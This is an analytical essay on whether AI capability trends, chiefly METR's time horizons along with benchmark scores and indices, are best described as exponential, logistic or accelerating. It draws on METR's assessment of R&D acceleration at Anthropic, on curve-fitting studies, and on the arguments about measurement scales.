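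A jump in test scores is even harder to interpret. After Claude Mythos Preview scored well above trend in the spring of 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed several explanations besides a research loop. A single model is weak evidence of a change in trend, and Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, so the company might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it couldn't repeat for every model. Or models might be acquiring general skills that help with all kinds of long tasks, which would make scores on those tasks grow faster than exponentially even if research didn't speed up. Todd doubted that the loop was the cause at that point.

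### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Telling these explanations apart requires data that companies rarely release. METR's staff worked with such data for eleven weeks to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, headcounts, and figures on training compute, the efficiency of its algorithms and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

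METR considered a marked acceleration surprising because returns to research diminish, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. After seeing the evidence, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range reflects their judgement of all the evidence and is wider than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark index.

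The estimate depends a good deal on the unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. According to Infobae, Anthropic had itself published a figure of 1.7 without the newest scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single step up at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that the internal scores rule this out.

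According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with wide uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI likewise credits reasoning models for the acceleration it found in public data. The staff METR interviewed described AI mainly as an assistant to human researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

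In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor. Given the dilution described in *My picture of the present in AI*, one would expect the gap between 12 and 2 even if the 12 were accurate.

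A doubled rate could still be a single step from one exponential to a faster one. There is weaker evidence that the rate is still rising. METR believes that AI's contribution has grown over time and saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. It found no strong diminishing returns and concludes that further acceleration is a significant risk.

METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too high. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR assumes. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would fit Todd's suggestion that the company was catching up. If that baseline rate was a quarter below normal, doubling it would be only a 50% increase over the normal rate.

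Outsiders can do little to resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted much of METR's roughly 100-page report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap.

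METR published a companion piece the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the measured acceleration is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

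### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepted that AI was helping to improve itself but denied that this would lead to runaway progress. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that large gains on AI benchmarks turn into much smaller gains in real research, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down. He still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he may be doing the same.

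The equation for the loop brings Naam's estimate closer to METR's, although the two look incompatible. On a scale where the loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, Naam puts the strength at 0.1 to 0.2. METR's figures can be converted to the same scale by assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's range. At a doubled pace, AI has then raised the rate of progress by a factor of 1.8, which gives a strength of 1 − 1/1.8, or 0.44.

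| Estimate | Speed-up from AI | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, loop 10 times too weak | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Naam, loop 5 times too weak | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| METR, pace 1.3 times the earlier rate | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| METR, pace twice the earlier rate | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| METR, pace three times the earlier rate | 2.6 | 0.62 |

METR's low figure matches Naam's high one, and even METR's high figure is below 1. So AI could have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic while the feedback loop remained too weak to sustain itself without more people and chips.

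However, the conversion is loose because it assumes growth has settled at a new steady rate. A loop with a strength above 1 would also double the pace at some point before accelerating further, so if growth at Anthropic is still accelerating, the true strength could be higher than the value in the table.

Naam's weakest claim is that there is no visible acceleration. He wrote before METR published its findings, and the strongest signs of a speed-up come from models that Anthropic had not released. His argument about falling returns is stronger, because Anthropic's benchmark index mostly measures well-specified work, where he would expect AI to look best. He also uses OpenAI's figures for its agents' success on real research tasks, which support him on that point.

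The loop could strengthen, because *s* rises as AI takes over more of the research. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Even then, a runaway would require *r* to be above 1. Davidson and Houlden's range for *r* runs from well below 1 to well above it, and a year of faster progress with partial automation does little to narrow that range.

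### How a feedback loop can end in a plateau

Even a loop strong enough to accelerate can't accelerate forever. There is presumably a best possible way to train a model on a given set of chips, and returns to research must fall as developers approach it. Davidson and Houlden include such a limit on software in their model. The supply of computing power could stop the acceleration earlier, since AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas.

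A small change to the logistic equation shows the resulting curve. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, *K* its ceiling and *c* a constant, with AI doing all the research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\varphi}\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right), \qquad \varphi = 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

When *φ* is zero, this is the ordinary logistic curve, whose percentage growth rate falls from the start. When *φ* is positive, the percentage growth rate rises at first, because better software speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. The rate peaks when *A* reaches *φ*/(1 + *φ*) of the ceiling, then falls to zero.

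With *r* at 1.2, *φ* is one sixth and the proportional growth rate peaks when *A* reaches one seventh of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's level, software improves 143-fold before the peak, or by about seven doublings, and its doubling time halves. An observer at the peak would have seen faster-than-exponential growth throughout, yet fewer than three doublings would remain. Absolute growth would keep increasing until *A* passed 54% of the ceiling, so on a linear scale the curve would still look as if it were accelerating.

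Whether people would experience this as a plateau depends on how high the ceiling is. If it is below what human experts can do, the time horizon flattens too. If it is above that level, the time horizon can become infinite before software quality levels off, because by then the system can complete every task that METR could time a person doing.

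## Whether the existing data can tell the curves apart

An exponential, an S-curve and a faster-than-exponential curve can give nearly the same values for every model released so far and still differ a thousandfold in their forecasts for the 2030s. The gap between a logistic curve and an exponential can be calculated exactly from their equations.

### How far a logistic curve falls below its exponential

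Let *E* be the exponential that a logistic curve follows while it is still far below its ceiling *K*. Rearranging the logistic formula gives a simple relation between the two:

$$\frac{1}{x} = \frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = E\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

The logistic curve equals the exponential with the same early growth, multiplied by 1 − *x*/*K*, where *x* is the logistic curve's current value and *K* is its ceiling. It is 10% below the exponential at 10% of the ceiling and half the exponential at the inflection point, as in the 64-hour example at month 24. On a chart, the shortfall looks like a delay. The table converts it to time, using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

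| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Delay behind the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2 days |
| 10% | 10% | 17 days |
| 25% | 25% | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 50% | 3.6 months |
| 75% | 75% | 7.2 months |
| 90% | 90% | 12 months |

The gap is harder to see than this in practice, because nobody knows *E* in advance. A forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same models, so the fitted line has a shallower slope, which hides part of the bend. Suppose that nine models lie exactly on a logistic curve, one doubling time apart, with the last at half the ceiling. A straight line through the logarithms of their horizons passes within 20% of all nine. The fitted doubling time is 12% longer than the early one, which is the only other sign that growth is slowing.

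The line explains more than 99% of the variation in those nine logarithms, even though the curve that generated them is about to flatten. According to Ge and colleagues, METR reported 98% for its own exponential fit. Such a high figure is therefore not evidence against a ceiling.

### The error in a single recent horizon

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and its upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. If progress were logistic, one measurement this imprecise could rule out an exponential only once the curve had reached 82% of its ceiling, well past the inflection point.

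Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate of the model's horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. Estimates for earlier models were also imprecise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of 2025's frontier models fell. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. It concludes that METR's chart shows the trend over several years but not over shorter periods.

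Averaging over many models reduces random error, but it doesn't remove errors that affect the newest models more than the rest. METR examined several errors of this kind in its March 2026 note.

One problem is that the fitted success curve is sensitive to results on very easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and those failures make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

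METR's task lengths are also uncertain. It estimates that 80% of human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, and these matter most for the strongest models. A rough correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but makes little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR is very unsure of the size of the reduction and can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

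A 36% cut is as large as the gap between a logistic curve at 36% of its ceiling and the exponential it followed early on. If the correction is right, METR's chart could have failed to show a bend of that size.

METR's chart could also show a slowdown that isn't real. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model whose ability improved at a steady rate would move through that range quickly and then seem to slow down. They see no reason why difficulty should rise steadily with length among longer tasks, so a future bend in the chart might come from the tasks. The effect on the overall trend has been small so far. Their direct estimates of ability, rescaled to match METR's chart, gave an almost identical plot.

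### Ceilings fitted to part of a curve

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis tested how accurately an S-curve's ceiling can be estimated from part of the curve. They fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data, varying the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis gives 95% confidence for much the same conditions.

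Time horizons don't meet the accuracy condition, since recent ones are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Nobody can check the other condition, that the data cover half of the curve, without knowing the ceiling.

Modis also warns that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noise makes this worse. His remedy is to run several fits with different weights on the data and keep the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

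Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain where the difficulty comes from. A logistic curve combines growth with damping, which is the factor 1 − *x*/*K*. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth and almost none about the damping, which is still close to 1. Noise makes the damping harder to estimate, but even perfect data may not be enough. Suppose that the damping factor is

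$$H(x) = \min\left(1,\; 2 - \frac{2x}{K}\right)$$

This factor stays at exactly 1 until *x* reaches half the ceiling, so the curve is a pure exponential until then. Two such curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours would be identical up to 50 hours, and no number of perfect measurements below that point could tell them apart. The ordinary logistic equation avoids this problem only by assuming that damping sets in gradually from the start. A forecaster who fits it to early data gets a definite ceiling because of that assumption.

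Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted too early tend to put the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. A July 2020 paper fitted a logistic model to the Covid-19 pandemic and predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. The single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons also puts the inflection point near the end of the data, five months before the newest model.

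Knowledge from outside the data helps in estimating a ceiling. In one of their simulations, Sandberg and colleagues used five noisy points from before the inflection to estimate a ceiling whose true value was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. They warn that any single estimate would be much less accurate than these averages. Time horizons have no maximum, so outside evidence about a ceiling has to come from the causes of progress, such as the supply of computing power.

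### Moss's four trajectories

The same ambiguity appears in METR's full task-by-task results. In February 2026, Jonas Moss reanalysed them in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* using item response theory, a method from educational testing.

Suppose that 200 students sit an exam with 50 questions. The percentage each one gets right is a poor measure of ability, because it depends on how hard the questions happened to be. Item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together. In the version Moss used, the chance that student *i* answers question *j* correctly is

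$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Moss treats the language models as students and METR's tasks as test questions. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. He then tried four curves relating a model's ability to its release date. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and a quadratic curve to faster-than-exponential growth. A power law can be either faster or slower than exponential. The fourth curve levels off at a ceiling.

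All four curves fit about equally well. Moss compared them using a standard score for predicting results left out of the fit, and their scores differed by at most about six points. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon differ far more. The table gives his average dates, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI could take over coding.

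| Trajectory of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

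The results METR had in February 2026 were therefore compatible with both a 125-year horizon around 2030 and a horizon that never reaches a month. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data left his initial guess about that date practically unchanged, so they contained almost no information about it. The data counted against only one shape, a power law slower than exponential.

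His intervals are too narrow, as he says, because he treated the human times as exact. He didn't have the individual timings needed to estimate their uncertainty.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that Moss had left out the older models, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. Moss added the older data and still found almost no difference between the curves, with scores now at most about three points apart. No smooth curve fit the change of pace around 2024 well. Moss hadn't tried a line with a kink, which he thought would look better than a plain straight line.

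The other exchange with METR staff was about 80% horizons, which Moss had said were roughly ten times too long. He argued that METR's numbers describe a task of average difficulty for its length, whereas users face a mix of easy and hard tasks, and the hard ones lower the success rate. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, so its numbers are already close to those for a mix of tasks. Moss accepted that he had described the method wrongly.

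The disagreement over the numbers remained. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's mixed 80% horizon was about 5 minutes and METR's was 42. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the difference arose because Moss, when calculating how much difficulty varies, had included tasks whose lengths METR's researchers had guessed. This dispute is about the level of the horizons, and a constant error in the level would not change the shape of the curve. But it shows how much a result can depend on defensible modelling choices.

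### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Moss mainly compared how well curves fit models that already existed. In April 2026, Epoch AI instead tested the curves on later models. It used four measures of capability: its own Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The method, expanding-window cross-validation, fits each curve to earlier data and tests it on later data. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. It then added the next model, fitted the curve again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of the last one in the fit.

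Epoch AI compared eight curves. The table gives the equation for each, with *t* for time and *y* for the score. For METR's data, *y* is the logarithm of the horizon.

| Curve | Equation | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Exponential growth |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One exponential for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one break | One or two straight segments | Exponential growth whose rate may change once |
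| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Growth rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Growth rate itself rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Horizon becomes infinite at a finite date |

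Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Across the three measures, the best-performing model used separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

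On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to be confident of detecting a change in the rate of progress.

None of the eight curves Epoch AI fitted levels off. Epoch AI required the coefficient on the quadratic's squared term to be zero or positive, so that curve could not turn downwards, and placed similar limits on the other smooth curves. The split and the broken line could change to a slower rate but not to a plateau. The study therefore tested whether progress had sped up, not whether it was levelling off. Epoch AI did not fit a logistic curve, though one might have done badly, as the one fitted by Ge and colleagues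 did.

The best-performing curve also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none existed. Cross-validation withholds the later scores from each fit, but the researchers already knew about reasoning models when they chose which curves to test. The split also isn't evidence that growth keeps accelerating, since two straight lines describe only one change of pace. A succession of S-curves could produce the same pattern.

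### What would separate the curves

More long tasks would help most. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and reported that the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. By the formula at the start of this section, a single measurement with an upper limit of 4.4 times the estimate excludes the exponential only when a logistic curve has reached 77% of its ceiling. With an upper limit of 2.3 times, 57% is enough, which the curve reaches five months sooner at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

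Such tasks are expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. At the same rate, a task that takes one working year would cost $100,000, and METR would have to find a programmer willing to spend a year on it.

Reducing measurement errors matters because growth rates are estimated from only a few models a year. Suppose METR tests seven frontier models released two months apart, and the true doubling time is 3.6 months. If each measured horizon is accurate to within a factor of two and the errors are independent, the fitted doubling time could be anywhere from 2.7 to 5.5 months. With errors as large as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the range is 2.2 to 9.8 months, which includes 7.2 months, the doubling time of a logistic curve at its inflection point. With errors of 20%, the range narrows to 3.3 to 4.0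 months.

The wait also depends on the height of the ceiling. The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and shows how many months pass before a logistic curve falls a given distance below its early exponential. A single measurement as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 would need an 82% shortfall to tell the curves apart.

| Ceiling | 20% below | 50% below | 82% below |
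|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Already passed | 6 | 14 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 13 | 20 | 28 |
| 10 working years | 25 | 32 | 40 |
| 100 working years | 37 | 44 | 52 |

Each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds about a year to the time needed to tell the curves apart. More precise measurement can save more than a year, since detecting a 20% shortfall instead of an 82% one shortens that time by 15 months. A ceiling of one working month should therefore be detectable during 2027, while one of 100 working years could remain undetectable until about 2030.

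These are minimum waits because they assume the forecaster knows the exponential exactly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's doubling time for models since 2023 as 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Over 20 months, the ends of that interval give horizons of about twice and about half the central forecast. A logistic curve with a ceiling of one working year would be at its inflection point by then, and its horizon would be hard to tell from the low end of the exponential forecast.

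Registering forecasts in advance would also prevent people from adjusting a curve after each new result. A useful forecast would specify the curve's shape and growth rate, the tasks, the success rate and the number of hours in a "month". Moss's dates come close to this. If models reach a one-month horizon before March 2028, the result will fall outside his interval for steady exponential growth and will be strong evidence against his saturating curve. It won't prove that growth is faster than exponential, because an exponential that became steeper once, around 2024, could reach one month just as early. To distinguish between those two, forecasters would need to register a date for a second threshold, such as a horizon of one working year, and check whether each doubling between the thresholds took less time than the one before.

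## Whether the shape depends on what is measured

Most of the curves so far plot METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours. Progress in the same models can follow a straight line or an S-curve when measured in other units.

### Benchmark scores

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, but the best models at the time solved almost none. The table lists some of the scores the foundation verified over the following year.

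| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 16% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (updated) | 85% |

The record rose by 31 points in the last two months of the table. It could then rise by at most another 15, so the curve had to flatten however much the models improved.

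FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, was at an earlier stage of the same path. Its record score rose from 13% in October 2025 to 19% in November and 31% in January 2026. In early 2026, Tier 4 scores therefore still had most of their range left to climb, while scores on the other test had little room left to rise, although the same few companies were setting the records on both. How soon a benchmark curve flattens depends on how hard the questions are as well as on how fast models improve.

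A score near a test's ceiling doesn't show that a model has mastered the subject. Second Thoughts reports that by 2018, language models had outscored people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

### The same models on three scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed maximum, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to it. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates its own version, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

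The next table compares Epoch AI's scores for four OpenAI models with their time horizons. The first three horizons are Lee's rounded figures, and the last, a working week, comes from press accounts of METR's November update. The ARC-AGI column shows expected scores on the original, easier version of the puzzles, derived from the two values given earlier (25% at an ECI of 140 and 72% at 150).

| Model | Released | ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | 50% time horizon |
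|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 2% | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 33% | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 72% | 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 99% | about 40 hours |

The ECI scores rise in nearly a straight line with one bend, gaining 16 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and 25 points in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra. The expected ARC-AGI scores follow an S-curve, and the horizons grow roughly exponentially.

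ECI and the time horizon nevertheless imply nearly the same pace of progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose 41 points and the horizon grew 600-fold, or a little over nine doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 4.4 points. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 3.8 months, which is close to the 3.6 months METR reports.

### How a steady gain produces all three shapes

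Item response theory, the method from educational testing that Moss applied to METR's tasks, explains why this happens. Suppose a model's ability *θ* rises by a fixed amount *g* each year, so that *θ* = *θ*₀ + *gt* after *t* years. A chart of *θ*, the quantity ECI estimates, is then a straight line.

For a benchmark of difficulty *b* and steepness *a*, the expected score is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta_0 + gt - b)}}$$

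This is exactly a logistic curve in time. Its ceiling is 100%, its early growth rate is *ag*, and its inflection point comes when ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. For a harder benchmark, the curve has the same shape but occurs later.

For the time horizon, suppose that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time *τ* that a person needs, so that *b* = *c* ln *τ*. The 50% horizon *h* is the length at which difficulty equals ability, which gives

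$$h(t) = e^{\theta/c} = h_0\,e^{gt/c}$$

The horizon grows exponentially, with a doubling time of *c* ln 2 / *g*. If *g* stays the same, none of the three curves changes shape, and ability keeps rising steadily even while the benchmark score levels off.

The ARC-AGI-2 scores offer a rough check. Converting each score *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) should turn a logistic curve into a straight line. The five converted values are −3.5, −1.7, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.7. They rise by about 0.5 a month on average, and the last step is among the fastest. The scores therefore show no slowdown before the ceiling began to limit them, but five scores from several companies, at very different costs per puzzle, cannot establish a precise rate.

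### Why capability has no natural unit

The equations treat *θ* as a quantity with equal steps, like temperature, but nothing outside the tests guarantees that the steps are equal. If one student answers six out of ten questions correctly and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. The scores rank the students but don't measure how far apart they are in ability.

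Claims about the shape of progress depend on the distances between models on a scale of ability. Saying that progress is speeding up requires knowing that a step at the top of the scale is as large as a step at the bottom. Saying that it is exponential also requires a true zero, because "twice as capable" has no meaning without one. Yet if *θ* ranks models correctly, so does *e*^*θ*, and a straight line on the first scale is an exponential on the second. Test results alone cannot show which scale is the real one. On this argument, "exponential" describes how a measure of AI systems grows, not how their intelligence grows.

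ECI's equal steps depend on the assumption that the same logistic curve links ability to scores on every benchmark, with only its position and steepness varying. A rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark then counts as the same amount of progress as a rise from 50% to 73%. A different S-shaped curve would fit many benchmarks about as well but space the models differently.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the shape of the trend. Many benchmarks written since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. An index weighted towards such tests will show a jump when those models arrive, even if their other abilities improved at the old rate. A similar problem could arise in METR's task set, which combines very short tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement will look faster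 once models reach them.

Epoch AI found acceleration in both ECI and METR's time horizons, but the two would be less independent than they seem if the mix of subjects changed in both. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so its mix of subjects is fixed. A changing mix could explain the 2024 bend, but this has not been established.

Treating hours as a measure of ability leads to odd results, even though hours have a true zero and equal steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, that one upgrade would have added more ability than all earlier work on AI combined.

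The exponential may partly result from measuring tasks by how long they take people. A doctoral student might solve in an hour a problem that would take a schoolchild months of study, but few people would call the doctoral student hundreds of times as able. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks become harder, steady progress through harder tasks will produce exponential growth when measured in hours.

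Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), also objects to using human time as the vertical axis. He praises the care put into METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed. In reply to a forecast that AI would soon do a reasonable job on the messiest tasks of over an hour, he mentions the test of finding the letter *r* in "strawberry". This takes a person about a second, but language models were notorious for getting it wrong, so the time a task takes a person is not always a good guide to how hard it is for a model.

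Some facts about progress are the same on any scale that preserves the order of results. These include the date on which a model first completes a given task and whether new models are better than old ones at all. People who disagree about whether progress so far has been linear or exponential may disagree only about units, but whether progress will stop is a factual question, because a complete halt is flat in every unit.

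### METR's raw scores and the conversion to hours

Some critics of METR's chart have noticed that the share of METR's tasks that models pass has risen almost in a straight line, with a steeper slope since about 2024. They argue that the exponential comes from converting this share to hours.

A simplified version of the conversion shows what they mean. Suppose that the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from *A*, the shortest, to *B*, the longest, and that a model passes every task up to its horizon *h* and fails the rest. If it passes a share *s* of all tasks, then

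$$h = A\left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{s}$$

METR's original tasks took from 1 second to 30 hours, a ratio of 108,000, or 16.7 doublings. Passing another 6% of the tasks therefore doubles a model's time horizon. If models pass another 20% of the tasks each year, the horizon doubles 3.3 times a year.

A METR researcher, speaking for himself, replied that the logistic curve METR fits to each model's results does not cause the trend, because many other curves give the same exponential growth. He showed that even a deliberately crude straight-line fit does. This answers the narrower charge that METR's statistics created the exponential, but not the point about units, because all of these fits still convert scores to hours on a logarithmic scale.

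But the conversion contains no dates. If models had needed twice as long for each additional 6% of the tasks, the doubling time would have lengthened and the chart would have bent. The steady rise is therefore a finding about the models, and the hours are measurements of how long people took. METR's choice of scale determines only whether the rise appears as a straight line or as an exponential.

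The formula gives a maximum horizon of 30 hours, at a share of 100%, which is why METR has to keep adding longer tasks.

### Hours, money and error rates

Hours are a useful measure outside the test because employers pay for labour by the hour. But a model that can do eight-hour tasks cannot necessarily do a day's work. Lee points out that jobs consist of connected tasks, often involve other people, and have goals that change. People may also disagree about whether finished work was done well.

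Progress inside OpenAI looks very different when measured in money. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents in mid-August 2026, at the prices it charges customers. The median was $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. This roughly fourfold rise in two months reflects greater use of the agents. Much of it came from running more of them at once, and nothing suggests that they became four times as good.

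A survey in the iXBT article comes closer to measuring value. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten would give up four people, it values six people with agents at least as much as ten without, a gain of about two thirds per person. The survey records stated preferences, not measured output, but repeating it would give a curve of the agents' value in staff and computing power, which matter to a company.

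Error rates matter wherever mistakes have serious consequences. When accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, the accuracy curve looks flat, but the number of mistakes has halved. If ability rises steadily, the error rate near the top of a benchmark falls at a constant percentage rate, at least until faulty questions keep it from falling further.

Developers also measure how well a model predicts text before any further training. The usual measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next.

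OpenAI published perplexity scores for its models in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Over those three years, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Perplexity measures only pre-training, so it doesn't reflect gains from reasoning and agent training. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI accepts that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

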